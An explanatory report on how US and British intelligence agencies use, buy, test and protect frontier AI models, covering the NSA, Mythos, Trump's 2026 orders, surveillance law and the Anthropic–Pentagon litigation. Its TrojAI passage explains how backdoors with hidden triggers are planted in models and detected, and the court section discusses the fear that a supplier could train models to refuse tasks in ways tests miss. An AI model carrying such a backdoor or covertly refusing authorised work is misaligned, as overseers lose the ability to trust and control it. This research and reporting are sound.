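# Intelligence agencies and frontier AI: security, cyber defence and the review of new models

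## What do intelligence agencies do, and why does frontier AI concern them?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats, work out what it means, and pass it to political leaders and military commanders. Some also guard their own government's communications and computers. Agencies use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to spy and to defend networks, and they help protect the companies that build the models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump also gave the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which unreleased models can hack well enough to call for government scrutiny.

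Much of this work is secret. The public record consists of presidential orders, official web pages, remarks by named officials, and press reports, often based on anonymous sources. Most of this record concerns the NSA.

### Signals intelligence and the NSA's two missions

The NSA, founded in 1952, is part of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It collects signals intelligence, which it defines as intelligence from the electronic equipment of foreign targets: their radars, weapons and communications systems. An agency can intercept a message as it travels over a radio link or cable, or break into the computer that holds it. A Defense Department manual divides signals intelligence into communications intelligence, electronic intelligence (chiefly radar emissions) and foreign instrumentation signals intelligence, such as the measurements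 that a missile under test radios to its engineers. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee for NSA director, referred to that definition in January 2026 in his written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, and said that it matches one the intelligence agencies had developed jointly. The NSA says it collects intelligence only on international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations and persons.

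The agency's other mission is protection. Its director oversees the security of national security systems and can issue binding directives to the departments that run them. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* summarises this legal category as federal information systems that involve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. The NSA also helps the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. The director also commands US Cyber Command, the military organisation for operations in computer networks, although the two bodies have separate legal powers and budgets.

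The NSA's missions of spying and defence conflict whenever it finds a new flaw in a product that both allies and adversaries use. Suppose its researchers discover an error in the software of a router used in offices all over the world. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the error to enter the network of a foreign ministry that owns the router, but American hospitals and arms makers with the same equipment stay exposed to any other government or criminal who finds it. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer repairs the software for all its customers, including the foreign ministry, and the NSA can no longer get in that way. US officials weigh disclosure against secrecy in such cases through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

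Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, produces the same conflict on a larger scale. A mathematical method that broke a widely used cipher would expose both foreign and American messages. Rudd told the senators that the NSA has a key role in meeting the "significant challenge of ubiquitous encryption" to foreign intelligence. In the same answers, when Senator Ron Wyden asked about forcing manufacturers to build in ways around encryption, Rudd replied that encryption is essential to the agency's protection of national security systems, but he did not say whether he would oppose such a requirement.

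There is still a case for keeping both missions in one agency, since each can help the other. Analysts who watch a foreign hacking unit may learn which American networks it is preparing to enter, and defenders can act on the warning. The NSA's recruiting page *Mission Is Just The Beginning* lists "combined defense and offense operations" among the agency's cybersecurity services. But the arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell which mission prevailed in a given decision.

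### Other American and British bodies

The US Intelligence Community has 18 members, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Members of the IC*. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees them, and the director's own office is one of the 18. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gives intelligence to senior policymakers and manages the collection of intelligence from human sources, meaning people who pass on secrets. It employs analysts as well as spies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both an intelligence agency and a police force. It works against foreign spies inside the United States, so it would normally investigate a suspected foreign agent on the staff of an AI company.

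Two civilian bodies that come up often in this subject are not on the list. One is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which defends the networks of civilian federal departments and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. In Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get defensive tools.

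The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the name has since changed again, because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", though the page's news items still use the older abbreviation. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, but it works alongside several. NIST runs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks that includes the NSA and, by May 2026, had participants from more than ten agencies.

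Britain's counterpart to the NSA, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), has the same two missions. Its news release *Our Intelligence and Security mission in the Internet age* (2009) calls them signals intelligence and "information assurance", the protection of government data. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does the public-facing work of the protective mission. It publishes guidance for businesses and citizens and helps organisations recover from attacks. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and other bodies. The NCSC describes itself as part of GCHQ, so a British company that reports a cyberattack to it is dealing with a branch of an intelligence agency, unlike an American company that calls CISA.

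The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not an intelligence agency, and is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release and publishes many of its results. AISI's *About* lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*.

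### Models, weights, flaws and tests

US intelligence agencies define a frontier model as any general-purpose system that performs close to the best of its day on public benchmarks or comparable tests. This definition comes from guidance by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which the House Republican Policy Committee quotes. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear. The narrower term "covered frontier model" refers to a model that the NSA director has found, under Executive Order 14409, to pass a classified threshold of hacking ability.

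A trained model consists largely of its weights, a huge set of numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a great deal of money, but anyone with access to the finished weights and enough storage can copy them. Whoever has a copy can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control and let customers send in questions. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and change.

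A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so named because they have had zero days to work on a repair. An attacker who finds one still needs an exploit, a piece of code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw to gain access. Finding flaws and developing exploits require somewhat different skills. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, but systems stay open to attack until their owners install it.

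Government testers want to know how far a model can go along that path. In a capability test, they give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated company network, and record how often it succeeds and how much human help it needs. These tests measure what a model can do when asked. AISI researches separately whether a model's safeguards prevent malicious use and whether the model behaves as its makers intend. A failed test is also weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a more patient tester.

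### Why the agencies are interested

Governments built or paid for much of the technology that intelligence agencies relied on in the twentieth century, including code-breaking computers and spy satellites, but private companies build the strongest AI models. Rudd told the senators that the NSA had worked on AI for more than six decades, starting with the search for patterns in encrypted data. But in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the agencies to speed up their purchasing to close the "capability gap" between the models that the public can use and those available to national security staff, in effect acknowledging that the public had better models.

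In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He would not say which companies the agency was talking to. An agency that buys models from companies depends on those companies and their regulators. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls.

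The models' skill at hacking is a more pressing reason for the agencies' interest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. OpenAI and other developers have since produced models with similar abilities. Such models can help the NSA with both its missions. According to Defense One, unnamed current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba did not confirm which models the agency uses.

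These abilities also change the decision whether to keep a flaw secret. An agency that keeps one secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon. That bet gets worse when several companies sell models that can search the same software and a rival state may have something nearly as good. On the other hand, an agency that can find new flaws quickly loses less when it discloses one. Which effect is larger would depend on how often different searchers find the same flaws and how quickly owners install repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", which is the NSA's double mission applied to models instead of flaws.

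In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", in a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency is well placed to know, but the quoted passages give no cases, and it was defending itself at the time. Two days earlier, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) had reported on the agency's alarm over AI and encryption, and the statement denied that the NSA was slowing the technology down. The claim is plausible even without secret evidence, because a thief would save so much by copying a model instead of training one.

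The NSA had set up an office partly with this threat in mind three years earlier. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. Clark (2023) reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that the centre would bring together the agency's AI and security activities and develop good practice, test methods and risk frameworks for AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Nakasone described AI security as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". He also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. The Record reported that the centre would sit inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies, and would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property.

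Congress wrote the centre into law in fiscal year 2025. Senator Mark Warner, in a question to Rudd, listed its legal duties, which include guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. But in his answers in January 2026, Rudd described its work as focused mainly on the Defense Department, the national security systems and the defence industrial base. Five months later, in NSPM-11, Trump gave the centre a role in forming partnerships with any willing frontier AI company. The help offered to these companies may include threat intelligence, joint exercises and help with vetting staff.

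### Chronology

- **28 September 2023:** The NSA announces its AI Security Center.
- **October 2024:** President Joe Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of unreleased models with advanced hacking ability.
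- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25 and tells the agencies to adopt frontier models faster.
- **December 2026:** The NSA and leading technology companies urge a faster move to newer encryption after AI-driven discoveries.

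## How do agencies use AI for intelligence, and what do they add to its development?

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or listen to. The NSA has long used software to reduce the amount staff must review, and general-purpose models could do more of that work, with less preparation for each new language or subject. It is hard to tell how much of it the models already do, because officials speak mostly about plans.

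Suppose the NSA intercepts a phone call in which two officers at a foreign missile base discuss a delayed delivery in a dialect that few Americans understand.

### From interception to report

The agency must first pick the call out of a crowded radio band or a cable that carries many others. Engineers can train software on examples to recognise a type of transmission, or even a particular transmitter. In 2017 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a programme on this called Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems. The NSA plausibly uses such methods, but DARPA's programme is evidence only of research into them.

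Next the agency filters what it has received and discards most of it. A traditional filter keeps communications to or from a listed phone number or email address, so it keeps the call if one officer's number is on the list. A language model could plausibly keep a call because of its subject, even if neither number was listed, but this use is not documented. It would need a transcript of every call, and running a large model over all of them would be expensive. It would also raise questions of surveillance law.

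There is better evidence that agencies have used automatic transcription. In 2015 The Intercept published files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which describe systems that turned speech into rough text so that analysts could search calls for keywords. IARPA, the research agency under the Director of National Intelligence, began its Babel programme in 2012 to fund research on keyword search in recordings of languages with few transcribed examples.

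IARPA started a translation programme called MATERIAL in 2017. A user typed a question in English, and the software searched for relevant speech and text in a less studied language and summarised the results in English. Babel and MATERIAL show that the agencies wanted these tools and paid for the research, but not how well the versions in daily use work. Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the transcription software writes "delivered" where the officer said "delayed", even a perfect translation will repeat the error.

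Analysts cannot read every translated call, so agencies need a way to rank the calls by importance. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said at a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He hoped that AI would get analysts "to the nuggets" faster, but said the agency was still "looking at how to use an AI" to sort much more material.

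Ranking is difficult because important messages are rare. Suppose an agency collects a million messages, of which ten matter, and its model flags 99 per cent of the important ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The model will flag about ten messages that matter and about 10,000 that do not. Analysts then have about a hundredth as many messages to read, but only about one in a thousand of those matters, so a flag is very weak evidence against the sender. The agency may never notice the important messages that the model misses. To estimate how many there are, people would have to read a random sample of the messages it did not flag.

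If the call ranks high enough, an analyst compares it with other information, such as satellite pictures of the base or messages from the supplier. Imbordino expected that analysts would soon use AI to evaluate scattered information "much more quickly" than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, had already told a military technology conference that "we live in a world of agentic AI", meaning models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, and that this was true "today, in the engagements we are in today", according to Breaking Defense's *'Hot competition'*. He did not describe a task that the NSA gives such agents, and he could equally have been referring to its adversaries.

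General Timothy Haugh, a former NSA director, said in 2024 that about 7,000 of the agency's analysts were using generative AI tools. Many analysts therefore probably have an AI assistant of some kind, but using frontier models to sort intercepts on a large scale was still mostly a plan in September 2026.

Finally, the analyst writes a report for a minister or commander. Models can draft such texts, but a fluent draft may not show that a key word was barely audible. Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, Defense One reported, but he was talking about compliance with the law. Someone who knows the dialect would have to go back to the recording to catch the error over "delayed".

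The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI system from the CIA that summarises unclassified material, public or bought, and answers follow-up questions about it. Osiris would not have handled the officers' call, which is secret. *Pioneering a New National Security*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, proposed software that gathers information from several sources and flags significant findings for a person to judge. The subjects it listed included child abuse, human trafficking and disinformation. Most of the paper is about what GCHQ could do, so it is weak evidence of how the agency was using AI at the time.

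### The NSA and Mythos

The best-reported use of a frontier model by an intelligence agency involves computer networks rather than intercepted calls. An agency that had broken into the missile base's computers could read about the delivery without waiting for a phone call to intercept. The same skill lets it find weaknesses in its own side's networks.

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Defense Department leaders were then trying to cut the department's ties with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Axios inferred that the government's need for cyber defence was outweighing the dispute.

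In an authorised test, the NSA's red teams, staff who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, tried the model on internal classified US networks. An exaggerated account of the result became public on 11 June, when Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, Rudd, said that the model had got into nearly all US classified systems in a matter of hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), which noted that the official did not say the model had exploited them in that time.

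The milder account is more likely to be right, because Warner was repeating a conversation and using it to argue for compulsory testing of new models. But officials also had a reason to play down holes in classified networks, and they have given few details on the record. It is hard to judge how impressive the result is without knowing, for example, how much the red team helped and what access the model started with. A tester who begins with a valid login has a much easier job than an outsider.

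The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Decoder added that the model could be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks, and that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The August New York Times report on tests against US military networks and those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran was more cautious, describing the use as experimental.

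Finding a weakness in a foreign network is a step towards entering it, but an agency could stop there. The reports together make it likely that the NSA was at least preparing to use Mythos against foreign targets. They do not establish that it has broken into any particular network with the model's help.

### What access to a model means

Defense One distinguished several arrangements that Kosiba could have meant when he said that the NSA wanted access to every model. They differ in who runs the computers, who can see the questions and who can end the arrangement.

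The simplest way for an agency to use a frontier model is through a service that the AI company runs. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through a service with FedRAMP authorisation, the US government's security approval for cloud products. The agency gets new versions quickly and does not have to buy chips. But its questions go to computers that someone else controls, and anyone who can see them can learn what the agency is interested in, such as a particular valve in a particular missile.

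An agency can avoid this by running a copy of the model inside a classified network, where the company cannot watch the work. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud system for US intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. A copy already in place may keep running if the agency and the company have a dispute, but the government has to supply secure computing and protect the weights, and it may fall behind as newer versions come out. Companies may also offer models adapted to the customer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 officials described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. They were also preparing to move all of the Defense Department's classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers within weeks. Running a copy on a government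 network therefore does not make an agency independent of its supplier if the two have a dispute.

A company can also lend an agency a model for security testing, even before its general release, but the permission covers only the agreed purpose. The NSA's red teams got Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme to give selected organisations early access, which later included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to the official who spoke to The Economist's editor, the red teams lost access to Mythos in June because their authority to use it came from Glasswing. Another source told Defense One that the NSA might still have earlier versions under other arrangements. So one part of an agency may have a model while another does not.

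In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump ordered the agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or degrade a system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can meet this requirement more easily with a copy of the system on government computers than with a service that the company can update or withdraw at any time.

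### Trump's orders on adoption

The memorandum, which the White House published on 5 June, also told the agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They are to adapt commercial or open-source products from large and small suppliers, but may build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They should share the results with other agencies where possible.

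Several of the orders had deadlines:

- By 3 September 2026, White House officials had to produce a plan, with the Defense and Energy departments, the DNI and the NSA director, to give every agency enough computing power. It was to cover high-security AI computing facilities and a "test range", a place to try out AI for national security tasks.
- By 3 October, the agencies had to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors.
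- By the same date, the DNI, the two departments and the NSA director had to start exchanges of data and models that work across separately secured networks.

Buying from several vendors gives an agency alternatives if a supplier fails or a dispute breaks out, and makes it harder for one company to dictate terms. It also creates more work, because each model needs its own security review and instructions that work well with one may give poor results with another. The facilities and the test range depend on money that Congress has yet to grant, since Trump made them "subject to the availability of appropriations".

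Sharing data and models could save the agencies from paying for the same work repeatedly. If the NSA trains a model to transcribe the officers' dialect, the CIA could use it on recordings from its own sources. But sharing could also expose secrets, which intelligence agencies divide so that each person sees only what the job requires. Without added controls, a model trained on reports from several secret programmes might reveal one programme's source to an analyst with clearance only for another. The exchanges would need either separate models for separate groups of users, which would lose part of the saving, or controls over what each model may learn.

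Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a turn from governance first to adoption first. The deadlines partly support that reading. The NSA director and the DNI had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, the same day the new purchasing rules were due, so the agencies had to design faster buying before they had common tests for what they bought. But Trump still required rigorous testing, and an agency with several suppliers has reason to want a common test to compare them.

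Some changes at the NSA fit these orders. Kosiba said in August that the agency was using "other transaction" agreements, contracts outside the usual purchasing rules, for its most urgent projects, according to AFCEA's *NSA Motivated by Threat Posed by China*. He promised to make doing business with the NSA "easier, I won't say easy". In September, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported a larger change, citing several unnamed sources. The NSA would replace its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and Rudd had given it 30 days to do so.

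Matishak's sources expected the agency's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to go to the global intelligence centre rather than the AI centre. They did not know what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA had planned to house its AI Security Center, so it is unclear which part of the agency AI companies will deal with. Paul Nakasone, the former director who founded the AI Security Center and joined OpenAI's board in 2024, thought the overhaul was "probably needed". But he warned that its success would depend on execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

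### What the agencies give back

The agencies also pay for research that private developers have less reason to fund. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, dealt with hidden backdoors. Someone who can tamper with a model's training can make it behave normally until its input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, a program that recognises traffic signs might read stop signs correctly but mistake any with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests will miss the fault unless they happen to include the trigger.

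NIST ran the programme's experiments. It trained large sets of models, planted backdoors in about half of them, and gave research teams labelled examples to practise on. The teams then submitted software to estimate the probability that each model in an unseen set contained a backdoor. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models. The two main approaches were to look for patterns in the weights that suggested a backdoor and to search for an input that would set off the unwanted behaviour.

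Both lines of work matter to an agency that buys its models, but they have limits. A detector trained on small models with familiar triggers may fail on a much larger model with a new kind of trigger. The methods also generally need the model's weights. An agency that only sends questions to a company's service does not have them, so it must either trust the company to look for backdoors or ask for closer access.

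In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped set up in 1999, funds young companies whose products the agencies might use. It usually combines the investment with a contract to adapt the product to an agency's needs. In the early 2000s it backed the data analysis company Palantir and Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. This approach works best when a company is small and a modest sum can influence what it builds. The developers of frontier models raise far more than In-Q-Tel could offer, so it is more likely to influence smaller firms that build tools around those models.

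The NSA also publishes advice on using AI safely. In April 2026 it joined the Australian Signals Directorate and others in issuing guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents. In May the NSA (2026) issued security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. The agency sees many attacks on networks, so its advice may cover dangers that a developer has not met. But industry had already designed and spread the protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, before the NSA helped to secure it with this advice.

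Under NSPM-11 the agencies may do more. Trump told them to give priority to research on making AI reliable and controllable, and suggested joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone". The test methods due in October could help outsiders if the government publishes them, though he allowed for some to stay secret. He also told the DNI to give priority to intelligence on foreign AI, much of which companies cannot lawfully gather themselves, and told the State Department to plan how to share findings with allies.

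### Do the agencies now follow industry?

The evidence strongly suggests that companies are ahead of intelligence agencies in general-purpose models. Trump acknowledged that the public had better models than national security staff, and he made adapted commercial products the default, with in-house development allowed as an exception. Anthropic's engineers reportedly went to the NSA, which also suggests that the company had some of the expertise needed to use its model. Agencies would have less reason to press for access to companies' models if they had better secret ones of their own.

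Agencies have kept large technical leads secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised essentially the same cipher that three academics invented in 1977 and named RSA. GCHQ did not make his work public until 1997, so until then anyone relying on published research would have thought the academics were first.

Agencies are much less likely to have a hidden lead of that kind in frontier models. Cocks needed little more than an idea, whereas a developer needs huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and many specialists that other employers also want. Trump's order for a plan to give the agencies "adequate" computing suggests that some of them lack it. Agencies could gain a narrower lead, such as better transcription of rare dialects or a secret method for attacking a cipher, with far less hardware, and outsiders could easily miss it.

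## What limits the agencies' use of AI for surveillance?

American surveillance law mostly governs how an agency gets information about people, how long the agency keeps it and who may search it. Few rules limit what an agency may infer from information it already holds, and AI makes such inferences much easier to draw. Some companies that sell AI models have set their own limits, which led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department in 2026.

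### The law on collecting information

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI must generally show a judge probable cause before it taps an American's phone in a criminal case. But the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad, and its decisions from the 1970s leave people little protection for information they give to a business, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court made an exception for location history, ruling that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of it from a phone company. The Court said it was not ruling on collection for national security.

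Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court reviews the agencies' procedures once a year. The agencies use the power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), and the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

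Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect the messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets and can later search them for an American's name or email address. Critics want such searches to require a warrant. The government argues that it has already obtained the messages lawfully.

That disagreement held up the law's renewal when it was due to expire in April 2026. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) says Congress extended it by ten days while members of both parties held out for a rule requiring the FBI to get warrants. The article was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supports the rule. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that Congress postponed the deadline again, but that further attempts failed and on 12 June the law was about to lapse.

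McDaniel explained that the court's approval lasts a year and that companies must keep handing over messages until it runs out, even if the statute expires first. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this requirement in court and stop cooperating in the meantime.

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most collection that falls outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, such as the NSA's interception of messages abroad with its own equipment. No court approves this work. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved for collecting, keeping and sharing information about "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents. Congress has set a five-year limit, with exceptions, on keeping private communications, but the executive branch can change most of the other rules by itself.

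Agencies also buy data. Phone apps and advertising firms gather people's locations and browsing habits, and brokers sell the records to anyone who pays. Agencies have generally maintained that they need no warrant to buy data that is openly on sale, because *Carpenter* concerned records that police had compelled a company to hand over. In December 2023 the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought some records of internet traffic, including traffic within the United States, but not location data from phones known to be in the country. In 2024 the DNI issued a framework with extra safeguards for sensitive purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

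### What changes when a model joins the records

Suppose an agency wants to know which Americans have been meeting a foreign diplomat it suspects of spying. It buys location records for a million phones in Washington. Each record contains an advertising ID, a time and a position, but no name. At one record per phone every 15 minutes, that is 96 million records a day and almost 2.9 billion in a month.

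Software picks out the phones that were repeatedly close to the diplomat's. It finds where each phone is at night and looks up the address in property records to get a likely name. Leaving names out of the data protects people very little. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million phone users and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. A language model can then read each person's public posts, court filings and employer's website, and write a profile that also mentions weekly visits to a cancer clinic and an afternoon at a divorce lawyer's office.

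The agencies believe the law did not require a warrant for any of these records, although the police would need one to get the same month of movements from a phone company. People also used to have some protection because surveillance took so much work. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the million phones would need more than 80 working years, so the agency would look only at people it already had some reason to suspect. With a model, it can search everyone's records and use the results to decide whom to suspect.

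Conventional software could match locations long before frontier models existed. Language models can also read untidy text in many languages, connect records that share no common identifier, and choose what to look up next. But they make mistakes. A search for people who are often near a diplomat will also return the waiter at the diplomat's favourite café, and the model may wrongly link someone else's divorce to the waiter.

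The rules on searching Section 702 data are also a poor fit for AI. Congress wrote them for a person who types in a name or an email address. If a model summarises a foreign target's messages and mentions an American who wrote some of them, the analyst learns about the American without having searched for anyone. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as a search.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has responded to such worries by promising that humans will check for legal compliance. These checks could stop an analyst from targeting an American without authority, but they would not help much in the example, where the agency may have broken no law. A reviewer who sees only the final list of 30 names also cannot check what the model concluded about the other 999,970 phones.

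### The two uses Anthropic refused

Companies can limit surveillance through the terms on which they supply a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of Anthropic's terms. Since March 2025 the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version of the company's Claude models for national security customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

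These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's questions to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. While the limits were in force, the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. On surveillance, Anthropic said AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", which is the problem in the example of the diplomat. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

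Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. It is hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger with treating it as indispensable.

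Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

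### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court in California and in Washington on 9 March because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before use. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

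The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to pause the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

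The judges disagreed partly about the risk itself. An installed copy of Claude does not change, which supports Lin. But the department would want newer models as the old ones became outdated, and a company could train those to refuse certain tasks. Lin replied that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such a change. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so the fear has some basis, but it applies to any supplier of a model that nobody fully understands. The government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

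On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Meanwhile the department could remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remained in force.

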